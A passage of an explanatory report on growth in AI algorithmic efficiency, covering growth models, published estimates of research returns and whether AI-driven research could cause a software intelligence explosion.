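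Disputes about particular models are hard to resolve without retraining them. A reader of Byrnes's post pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a test of common sense using about a tenth of the compute, and attributed this tenfold gain to algorithms. Byrnes replied that Gopher's developers had about 20 times as much text from books, so the gain could equally have come from data. Some improvements don't belong clearly to either category. Another reader argued that synthetic data is itself the product of better algorithms, and that the exercises developers now write for reasoning models would be useless without the training method that uses them.

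The extrapolation also depends on which kind of data improvement continues. Most of the datasets in the experiment were selected from the same archive of web pages, which the experimenters describe as consuming a finite stock. Human experts and AI systems can produce new data, but the experiment didn't test how much that helps. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow an acceleration driven by AI research but not stop it.

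### Engineering limits and the cost of repeating GPT-2

In a post he describes as a quick attempt by a non-expert, Byrnes tries to estimate how much each cause contributed to the improvement of language models since 2018. He has never trained a language model. He estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improved efficiency less than tenfold from 2018 to early 2026, or about 30% a year. At that rate, efficiency doubles about every two and a half years.

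Byrnes reaches tenfold by allowing two- to threefold for mixture-of-experts models, less than 1.5-fold for the small changes in the MIT study, and a further twofold, which is a guess, for techniques that the study left out. His total was three- to fivefold in the first version of the post, and he raised it after readers listed omitted techniques. One reader suggested an optimiser called Muon and said it gave about a twofold improvement alone. A member of the MIT team replied that their study covers innovations only up to mid-2023 and so deliberately excludes Muon. Byrnes also leaves out the methods that let models handle long documents, which he thinks are very important but doesn't know how to quantify.

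He treats engineering optimisations separately. These make better use of particular chips, for example by dividing the work among them more efficiently or storing numbers with fewer digits. They can make an early, careless implementation perhaps 20 times more efficient, but the gains are limited because a chip can't exceed its maximum speed and a number can't take up less than one bit.

Published figures for large training runs are consistent with this. Developers used about 30% of their chips' theoretical capacity in one run in 2019 and between 38% and 55% in several runs from 2022 to 2025. For a run at 40%, perfect engineering could increase the capacity used by at most a factor of 2.5, or 1.3 doublings. Engineers have had to work hard even to keep this share flat, because larger clusters of chips spend more time exchanging data.

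That work is easy to count twice. Suppose a company buys more chips and its utilisation falls from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back to 60% and may report a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. A forecaster who has already counted the new chips in full as growth in compute should not add that gain, because utilisation has only returned to its original level.

As a check on his division, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small open-source project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Karpathy gives the cost of training it as $73, for three hours on eight modern chips. He puts the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 at about $43,000, for a week on 32 older ones. The cost therefore fell about 600-fold in seven years, halving every nine months. Byrnes suggests that it might break down like this:

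| Cause | Factor |
|---|---|
| Better data | 8 |
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Engineering optimisations | 2.5 |

The factors multiply to 600. Excluding cheaper hardware leaves a 100-fold improvement, or a doubling about every 13 months, which would support a yearly doubling of software efficiency. Learning algorithms alone would have doubled in efficiency only about every three years, too slowly to support a yearly doubling of algorithmic efficiency in the narrow sense.

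Byrnes chose these factors to show that his account could fit the total. He didn't measure them or, he says, check the details, and other divisions would also fit. Anyone with a modest budget could test his division, since nanochat and its training data are public. The comparison shows only how much cheaper it has become to repeat an old result, which is catch-up rather than progress at the frontier. Because the model is small, the comparison would also hardly reflect innovations that help only at large scale.

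### Post-training and recent models

None of these experiments measured the gains from post-training, which account for much of the recent improvement in AI. The MIT team cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, but excludes this gain from its total because reasoning models came after the period it studied and cost much more to run.

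Post-training gains may depend on scale too. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and a program rewards correct answers. A model too weak to solve any of them gets no rewards to learn from, so the method works badly or not at all below a certain size. Forethought thinks it rather likely that such techniques depend strongly on scale, but acknowledges there is no conclusive evidence and no agreed way to test this.

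Anson Ho observed in early 2026 that AI systems had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If efficiency gains came mainly from scale-dependent innovations, there should have been little progress that year. Ho thinks better data is the more likely cause, though he adds that better data could itself make models improve faster with scale.

Josephson reports that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for the largest LLaMA 3.1 model. He classifies the innovations that helped DeepSeek most as scale-dependent, which makes it harder to treat the result as evidence of rapid progress with limited hardware. In his account, the company needed less compute than its rivals, but still enough for those methods to be effective.

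Ho suggests repeating the experiments with much more compute and including data and post-training. That would be expensive, because testing whether a gain grows with scale requires training models with the old method at large scale too. If the MIT extrapolation is right, an LSTM would need more than 10,000 times as much compute to match a model trained with today's methods on 10^23 FLOP. Nobody could run that comparison, so researchers will have to measure the advantage over a few more orders of magnitude of compute and extrapolate the rest.

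## Growth models in which AI does the research

The estimates so far assume that efficiency rises steadily over time. In growth models, efficiency rises because of research, so a forecaster can use them to work out how the doubling time changes when the supply of research stops growing or when AI systems provide it.

### The law of motion

Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. For AI it becomes

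dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β).

A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. R is research effort, which combines researchers' work with the compute they use for experiments. The constant δ is the productivity of each unit of effort. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the rate of progress, and if λ is 0.5, doubling effort makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β, which is above zero, measures how much harder improvements become to find as efficiency rises.

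Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, δ × R^λ × A^(−β). The last factor shrinks as A grows, so the growth rate stays constant only if effort rises enough to make up for it. That requires

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R.

The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research. With r = 1, research effort has to double every year for efficiency to double every year. With r = 2, effort has to grow only 41% a year, and with r = 0.5 it has to quadruple every year. In the example near the start of this report, each doubling needed three times as much work as the last, which corresponds to an r of about 0.63.

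Cunningham and colleagues cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors found that steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors took ever more research effort. AI developers have increased their effort very quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Any efficiency gains developers made in those years therefore relied on rapidly growing inputs.

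The equation also explains why past progress could look so regular. If effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually does too, whatever the value of r. A period of steadily rising investment should therefore produce a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but this doesn't show that the line would continue without the rising investment. With r = 1, if effort began to double every two years instead of every year, efficiency would eventually do the same.

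### When research effort stops growing

Suppose r and λ are both 1, so β is also 1. The factor A^(1−β) is then always 1, and the equation reduces to dA/dt = δ × R. If effort stays constant, efficiency rises by the same amount each year. If efficiency starts at 1 and reaches 2 after one year, it reaches 4 after three years, 8 after seven and 16 after 15, so successive doublings take 1, 2, 4 and 8 years.

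At that rate, closing a gap of 10^6 would take about a million years, compared with 20 years under steady yearly doubling. With higher returns of r = 2, each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the last, and 20 doublings still take about 2,500 years. A forecaster who projects a fixed doubling time for decades is therefore also projecting decades of growth in research effort, unless something else takes over from human researchers and their budgets.

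### When AI supplies the effort

Now return to the earlier case in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of efficiency also doubles the research effort. This assumes that efficiency gains carry over from training models to running them. Research effort is then C × A, where C is the compute devoted to research. As Ord shows, substituting this for R gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

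The growth rate is now proportional to A^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Since β = λ/r, this factor equals 2^(λ(1/r − 1)), or 2^(1/r − 1) when λ = 1. The table shows the result for three values of r, with λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes one year.

| r | Each doubling, effort frozen | Each doubling, AI supplies the effort | 20 doublings with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
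| 0.8 | 2.4 times as long as the last | 1.19 times as long | 164 years |
| 1 | 2 times as long | the same time | 20 years |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times as long | 0.89 times as long | 8.3 years |

Once AI does the research, steady doubling requires r to be exactly 1, with progress slowing down if r is lower and accelerating if it is higher. With human researchers, any value of r could produce steady doubling. A forecaster may therefore get a good estimate of the doubling time from the years before automation and still learn little about what happens afterward.

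The value of r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, and λ affects how quickly. If AI researchers duplicate much of one another's work or wait for experiments, so that λ is 0.3, the three paths lie much closer together. Twenty doublings then take about 34 years at r = 0.8 and about 15 years at r = 1.2.

Growth in compute can also sustain progress when r is below 1. With r = 0.8, the feedback is too weak to sustain itself on fixed chips, but efficiency could keep doubling every year if compute for AI researchers doubled every four years. Cunningham and colleagues add a further loop, in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for chips and data. Their condition for acceleration adds the strengths of the loops together, so a software loop with a strength of 0.8 could reach the required 1 if loops through the economy supplied the other 0.2. They expect the economic loops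 to work more slowly.

The feedback comes from using the results of research to buy more researchers. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) applies this argument to the whole economy and finds that models of this kind generally produce explosive growth once reinvested output can increase the supply of labour, even if ideas get harder to find. AI makes that increase possible because a company can spend its profits on more AI workers, whereas it can't use them to create more people.

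The assumption that research effort rises in proportion to efficiency may be too generous. Cunningham and colleagues give a more general condition, in which r multiplied by the responsiveness of research effort to efficiency must exceed 1. If doubling efficiency raised effective research effort by only 41%, or half a doubling, r would have to exceed 2. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Whitfill call the data and models behind such work flawed.

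### The case for a software intelligence explosion

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set out the argument for acceleration in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI can do the work of any remote researcher at a leading AI company and that the amount of computer hardware stays constant.

Their argument has two steps. First, soon after such AI exists, its developer could run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would become much faster. With only this one-off increase in effort, the speed-up would fade as the easier ideas ran out. Second, progress would keep accelerating if r exceeds 1. Eth and Davidson compare growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of human researchers and conclude that efficiency has probably grown faster, which would put r above 1.

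They also think efficiency gains understate what researchers have achieved. A company that halves the compute needed for training can train a model of the same quality with less compute, or use the same compute to train a better one. Other advances, such as using human feedback to train a model to be a helpful assistant, added abilities that hardly show up as savings in compute. If smarter AI researchers contribute more than additional copies of the old ones, the feedback loop is stronger than the number of copies implies.

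Eth and Davidson consider two obstacles. Fixed compute limits how many experiments the AI researchers can run, and training each new generation of models could take months. They respond that better algorithms have historically let experiments and training runs use less compute, so developers could keep shortening them. This is plausible while such savings last, but it assumes that they'll arrive fast enough. Estimates of r have to account for how strongly fixed compute limits progress.

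### Simulating the acceleration

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, turns this argument into a simulation. It tracks software in the broad sense, where a doubling is any improvement as useful as running twice as many AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden assume software has recently doubled every three months by this measure, twice as fast as training efficiency.

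They imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, but because compute for experiments stays fixed, they assume that software progress speeds up only two- to 32-fold, with a median of eightfold. The simulation starts by dividing the recent doubling time by this speed-up, which at the median turns three months into about 11 days. It then repeats three steps:

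1. Double the level of software and add the time this took.
2. Multiply the doubling time by a factor that depends on r, as in the law of motion.
3. Reduce r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero when software can't improve any further.

The initial value of r ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. In the median case, λ is 0.6 and research effort rises with the square root of AI labour, so quadrupling the AI workforce doubles effort. With these values, the second doubling takes only about 3% less time than the first.

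Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation with many random combinations of inputs. They report how often it produces several years' worth of AI progress, measured at the recent pace, in a shorter time.

| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They attribute half of recent progress to software and half to compute, so matching three years of overall progress with software alone requires six years' worth of software improvement.

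The feedback has surprisingly little effect on the one-year results. Six years of software improvement in one year requires a sixfold pace, and the assumed range for the initial speed-up gives a 60% chance of at least that. Ten years of progress requires a 20-fold pace, which has a 17% chance. These figures assume no acceleration or slowdown after the initial jump, yet they almost match the simulation's 57% and 18%. Runs that speed up and runs that slow down seem to roughly cancel out over a year.

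Feedback matters more for the shorter window. Fitting ten years of progress into four months requires a 60-fold pace, well above the largest initial speed-up in the range, so every run that achieves this must have accelerated.

The initial speed-up is therefore one of the most important inputs, and it is based largely on opinion. Five researchers surveyed about the effect on overall AI progress gave estimates ranging from twofold to 20-fold. Other estimates came from interviews about working with less compute and from the simulation's own growth equation, which gave 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median to be cautious. A LessWrong commenter on *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in its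 exact numbers.

### How much improvement might be left

Physical and mathematical limits cap how far feedback can raise efficiency. Davidson and Houlden guess that software will still have 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of improvement left, or about 20 to 53 doublings, when AI takes over the research. They use human learning as a halfway point in this estimate.

A human brain performs roughly 10^24 operations during a lifetime of learning. They suppose, as a toy calculation, that the first AI able to automate AI research will need 10^28 FLOP of training to match a human expert. Human learning would then be four orders of magnitude more efficient, which they widen to between two and six to allow for uncertainty. They then list ways in which learning could be more efficient than it is in people:

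| Possible improvement on human learning | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| More data for a brain of the same size | 10- to 100,000-fold |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3- to 10-fold |
| Better teaching material | 3- to 300-fold |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3- to 100-fold |
| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3- to 10-fold |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3- to 30-fold |
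| Better coordination between minds | 3- to 10-fold |

The first entry has the widest range. A brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between its cells. At one piece of data a second, it takes in about 10^9 in 30 years. The Chinchilla rule for language models is that a network should learn from about 20 pieces of data per connection. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the rule might be completely different for brains.

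Multiplying the low guesses gives about four orders of magnitude, and the high ones give 14. They reduced the upper figure to ten because the high end seemed extreme and some gains might overlap. They then added the two to six orders of magnitude between the first such AI and human learning, which gives a final range of six to 16.

The gains could overlap more than that correction allows. In the experiments on small language models described earlier, innovations saved much less compute together than their separate gains implied. Davidson and Houlden left the low end at four orders of magnitude, although it also comes from multiplying seven guesses. They acknowledged that gains of this size would far exceed anything on record. Epoch AI had found that the cost of training a model equal to GPT-2 fell a hundredfold over three years, but had found no examples of much larger gains over any period.

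The ceiling also affects the speed of progress long before software reaches it. In the simulation, r falls steadily, so a starting value of 1.2 drops to 1 after a sixth of the remaining orders of magnitude, and progress stops accelerating. If 11 orders of magnitude remain, this happens after a little under two. Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude, while Davidson and Houlden expect at least several. In Davidson and Houlden's central case, however, most of that progress would come after the acceleration had ended, at a fast but falling pace.

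The gradual fall in r is an assumption. Returns could worsen much sooner if further improvements required enormous experiments, or they could stay high until software was within a factor of ten of its limit.

### How long one round takes

Without a ceiling, efficiency under the law of motion becomes infinite at a finite date whenever r exceeds 1. In the example with r = 1.2 and λ = 1, this happens after 9.2 years. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field believes this would really happen, and other equations avoid the infinity.

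In one of Ord's examples, A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log(A) because they learn a little from one another. A therefore grows at a rate proportional to A × log(A). Its doubling times shrink roughly like the series 1, 1/2, 1/3 mentioned earlier, so A never becomes infinite. He concedes that duplicated work or a shortage of ideas could easily rule out this exact pattern.

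Ord's main objection is that the law of motion treats improvement as continuous, while AI development proceeds in rounds. A system helps design its successor, which can contribute to the next system only after developers have trained and deployed it. Ord calls the time for one round the generation time.

Suppose every round takes three months. The first doubles efficiency, the second quadruples it, the third raises it eightfold and the fourth 16-fold. Efficiency rises 1,024-fold over the year, and its average doubling time falls from three months in the first round to about three weeks in the fourth. The doubling time keeps falling if the gains keep growing, but efficiency stays finite at every date because there are only four rounds a year.

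Ord proves that efficiency reaches infinity at a finite date only if the rounds of improvement shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period, and the gains add up without limit. Larger gains can't make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. If the nth round takes 1/n years, no gain per round is large enough, but if it takes 1/n^1.01 years, an addition of only 1/n per round is enough.

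AI could shorten many of the loops through which it improves itself, but each probably has a minimum generation time. Ord notes that some loops take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software around it, but they cover a small part of what makes an AI good at research and would probably soon run out of improvements. A better training method takes months to pay off, and a new way of manufacturing chips can take decades.

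This could delay even a finite threshold. If each round took at least three months and doubled efficiency once, 20 doublings would take at least five years, however high r was. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their simulation in which developers spend part of each improvement on shortening training runs. If software would otherwise have doubled five times before the pace of progress doubled, it now had to double six times. The results barely changed, but this version lets training runs keep getting shorter as progress accelerates, so it omits Ord's minimum.

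If rounds stop shrinking and each improves efficiency by the same percentage, efficiency returns to doubling steadily, but at a faster rate. With weekly rounds and a 10% gain from each, it would double about every seven weeks. Ord considers this quite plausible. He describes growth that starts at the steady pace of human research, accelerates as AI shortens the rounds, and then continues at the faster, steady pace of AI research until it nears a ceiling.

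Ord's argument makes an infinite rate of progress much less likely, but it doesn't rule out a dangerously fast one. If AI sped up research tenfold and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress at the earlier pace. His argument also implies that a value of r above 1 today is only some evidence of acceleration, because a forecaster would also need to know how r is changing and how short a round can become.

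He also notes that these equations describe an explosion in efficiency, or in the amount of AI labour, and do not directly model intelligence. He treats them as a lower bound in one respect, because AIs doing the research could also work on making their successors smarter. But even with unlimited efficiency, AI might remain weak at tasks that can't be scored automatically, since much recent progress has relied on automatic scoring.

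### Growth spurts

The law of motion treats efficiency as a single quantity and assumes that AI can improve every part of it. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will very likely help with some parts of model training more than others, which could produce a temporary "growth spurt".

Suppose training depends on two processes, and the total compute is the sum of what each uses. AI keeps doubling the efficiency of one process, while the other stays the same. If the first process originally used 90% of the compute, overall efficiency rises as follows.

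| Doublings in the process AI improves | Overall efficiency |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 6.4 |
| No limit | 10 |

The first doubling in the improved process nearly doubles overall efficiency, but the fourth adds only about a third. At first, the feedback might be strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. As the other process comes to account for most of the cost, further gains have less effect, and the acceleration stops even if r for the improved process is still high.

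A spurt can also end because the process that AI is improving reaches its own limit, like the component mentioned earlier that had only one doubling left.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as making a trained model run faster. It may help less with designing new architectures, which take many resources to test. AI could also improve quickly only at the skills that AI research requires, and improve little at work elsewhere in the economy that is harder to test. Rapid progress that has stalled could resume if AI began to improve the process holding it back, so a few quick doublings followed by a pause would be consistent with either a temporary stall or a permanent slowdown.

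## Estimates of the strength of the feedback

In the growth models, what happens after AI takes over research depends mainly on whether r, the returns to research, is above or below 1. Researchers estimate r with data from the years before automation, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. This assumes that both rates were roughly constant over those years.

### Published values of r

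*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, collects the published estimates and adds a new one. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho studied computer chess in 2024, and Ho and Whitfill studied computer vision and language models in 2025.

| Source | Basis | Central value of r | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
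| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Input to their simulation | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Some of the central values are above 1 and others are below it, and only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1. The six estimates are not independent, because both of Forethought's papers (Eth and Davidson; Davidson and Houlden) draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues.

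Tadepalli estimates that research effort has grown about 2.4-fold a year, based on headcounts at leading AI companies since late 2022. Dividing various efficiency rates by that figure gives very different values of r.

| Assumed growth in efficiency per year | Doubling time | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09-fold (MIT team, scale-independent gains only) | about 8 years | 0.1 |
| 1.7-fold (Hernandez and Brown) | 16 months | 0.6 |
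| 2-fold | 1 year | 0.8 |
| 2.7-fold (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 8.4 months | 1.15 |
| 3.2-fold (cost of running models, hardware removed) | 7.1 months | 1.4 |
| 10-fold (Anson Ho's 2026 guess) | 3.6 months | 2.7 |

On these figures, r is above 1 only if efficiency doubles faster than once every 9.7 months, so a forecaster who assumes a yearly doubling would put r a little below 1. In that case, if AI took over the research on a fixed stock of chips, each doubling would take longer than the last.

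The lowest rate is probably too low even if compute stays fixed. It excludes the entire gain from switching to transformers because that gain grows with scale, but transformers also saved compute in small training runs.

Changing the measure of research effort can also move r above or below 1. Tadepalli's r of 1.07 uses a baseline rate of efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year. If research effort includes compute for experiments as well as staff, it has grown about 3.2-fold a year and r falls to 0.8. If it means research and engineering staff across the whole sector, it has grown only about 23% a year and r rises above 4.

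The two growth rates also often come from different periods. Some of the efficiency estimates go back to 2012, while the staff figures start in late 2022. If staff grew more slowly in the earlier years, dividing the older efficiency growth rate by the recent staff growth rate underestimates r.

### Two conditions for acceleration

The usual growth model treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

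In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks that all have to get done. AI can do some of them and only humans can do the rest. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a unit of compute produces on those tasks. Self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough, because each fails without the other:

- If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans hold everything up. On Tadepalli's baseline assumptions, when AI can do half the tasks, research output can never exceed about six times what the humans would produce alone, however cheap AI becomes. At 90% of tasks, the limit is about 370 times.
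- If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, which leaves less compute for each. The total amount of AI labour doesn't grow.

Each condition has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the yearly growth rate of efficiency (0.92) by that of staff (0.86) and gets 1.07. The growth rates are in natural logarithms, so efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold.

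The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of running models, because that cost determines how many AI researchers a given number of chips can support. The other half is split equally among the 2024 estimate for language models, the estimate for computer vision and the MIT team's estimate of scale-independent gains.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead, and assumes that AI can do every task up to its horizon and none beyond it. He estimates how much of researchers' working time goes into tasks of each length by fitting a curve to METR's longer tasks, and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work left to humans.

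The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. Software alone would then shrink the human share of the work by about two-thirds a year. That is 3.45 times as fast as the condition requires, so capability seems to meet it easily, and efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck.

The capability figure is uncertain because the curve rests on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, and METR has no measured human time above 18.5 hours in this sample. Starting the fit at one hour instead of four would lower the 3.45 to about 1.4. If AI's work also could not compensate at all for a shortage of human work on the remaining tasks, that number would fall further, to about 0.5, and the condition would not be met.

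To combine these uncertainties, Tadepalli drew the six inputs at random 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of draws. Only the capability condition held in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%.

The efficiency rate has the most influence on whether a draw produces acceleration. Learning its exact value would remove, on average, 45% of the variance in that outcome, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency rates produced acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

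### Why 49% is not a probability

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the chance of an intelligence explosion. It is the share of draws from ranges that he chose to cover the published evidence, and other reasonable choices would change it. Giving his four efficiency estimates equal weight would lower the efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.92, and the share of draws that meet the efficiency condition from 56% to about 42%. Dropping the lowest estimate and keeping the relative weights of the others would instead raise that share to about 69%.

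The ranges are also narrower than the spread of the sources' estimates. Nearly all the simulated efficiency rates lie between 0.42 and 2.02. The MIT team's figure of 0.09 lowers the average but almost never occurs in a draw, and Anson Ho's figure of tenfold growth, equivalent to a rate of 2.3, rarely does.

The model also omits several factors that could change the answer. It doesn't include the compute needed for experiments, which could slow progress. It also excludes the possibility that AI has better research judgement than any human or automates research completely. An estimate of the probability would have to account for these factors, which the simulation can't do.

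Knowing whether the returns, r, are above or below 1 would reveal little about the speed of progress. Suppose AI does all the research, the first doubling of efficiency takes a year, and duplicated work causes no losses. At r = 1.07, each doubling takes only about 4% less time than the last, and ten doublings take a little over eight years. Progress would accelerate, but over a decade it would look much like steady doubling. Ten doublings take just under three years at the top of Tadepalli's interval, r = 2.52, and more than 3,000 years at the bottom, r = 0.45.

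### How much each better model speeds up research

To study the feedback, Cunningham and colleagues consider how much more research AI companies get done when their models improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. AI companies could measure this increase in research. Ho, Denain and colleagues built the index by combining scores from many tests.

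They find that the feedback sustains itself if one extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Across models, the index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows 2.7-fold (by a factor of e).
2. If better algorithms work like extra compute, a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency also adds 6.5 points.
3. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1.
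4. With r at 1, a gain in efficiency must raise research effort by the same proportion to keep progress going. So 6.5 points must bring about 2.7 times as much effective research, which comes to about 15% a point.

The estimate of the actual figure starts from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time didn't clearly show that AI sped up engineering at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have reported a fourfold speed-up from using a recent model. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. A gain of 15% a point would have compounded to a more than ninefold speed-up.

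Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold speed-up would mean a gain of only about 4% per point. Staff time is only one input to research, so research output rises by less than staff speed does. The calculation is also imprecise because the staff were describing Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

The 15% threshold is no more certain, because it depends on r. If r were 1.89, the value Ho and Whitfill found for language models, the threshold would fall to about 8%, and a gain of 9% would be enough. With the chess value of 0.83, it would rise to about 19%. The conclusion that feedback is currently too weak therefore depends on r being close to 1, unless the true speed-up is well below fourfold.

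Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless think the feedback is getting stronger. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points would not show such a trend. If the gain from each point started near zero and rose steadily to give an average of 9%, the latest gain would be about 17%, already above the threshold. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the gain from each successive model.

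They also suggest estimating the gain from what companies spend. Older data on the trade-off between training and running models imply that one point of capability is worth as much as 15% to 30% more AI researchers. How much that adds to research output depends on how much AI researchers contribute to it, which their share of the research budget should reflect if companies spend efficiently. The gain would reach the 15% threshold only if running AI researchers took up between half and all of that budget. Companies don't publish this share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, but it could still be small if it started from a tiny base.

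Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment that gives a reason for caution. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off once they had spent a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and their returns diminished much more slowly. Giving the agents more compute to run on would have produced little further progress.

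### Whether labour can replace compute in experiments

AI could supply an enormous amount of research labour without giving developers more chips for testing ideas. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for a lack of compute indefinitely, but if it is below 1, a fixed supply of compute limits research effort however much labour is added.

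The limit is very sensitive to σ. The table assumes that labour and compute start with equal weight, and that labour then becomes unlimited while compute stays fixed.

| σ | Greatest possible increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0.67 | 4-fold |
| 0.83 | about 30-fold |
| 0.9 | about 500-fold |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers an elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor of 0.83. At that value, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold, though that would still be extremely fast. At 0.5, the compute bottleneck would prevent almost any acceleration.

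Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The data run from 2014 to 2024 and contain only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They looked at how much compute the companies used per employee as wages rose relative to the price of compute. If companies use far more compute per employee when compute becomes relatively cheaper, compute and labor are probably good substitutes.

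Two ways of measuring compute gave contradictory estimates of σ. Measuring it in total operations gave 2.58, which means that labour easily replaces compute. Measuring it in frontier experiments, which are close in size to a company's largest training run, gave −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

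The two answers differ because the price of an operation fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. Companies shifted their spending from staff towards compute. Because each operation was getting cheaper, this shift looks like a willingness to replace staff with compute. But training runs grew so quickly that a frontier experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. Companies spent more on experiments anyway, which suggests they couldn't do without them.

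Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The first has better data behind it, but if it described research correctly, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer so drastically. The second depends heavily on their guess that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, which they based on one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This guess makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption. The exact fraction doesn't matter, but if it changed much over the decade, the estimate could be badly wrong.

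The first result is also less robust than Whitfill and Wu claim. They describe their alternative calculations as qualitatively similar, but adjusting the price of compute lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below 1 but close enough that the true value could be on either side.

In their model, if σ is below 1 and compute stays fixed, efficiency can explode only if it would also have exploded with human researchers alone, which they find fairly implausible. An r above 1, estimated from years when compute for experiments was growing rapidly, would then not indicate what AI researchers could do without that growth.

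### How much compute past innovations took

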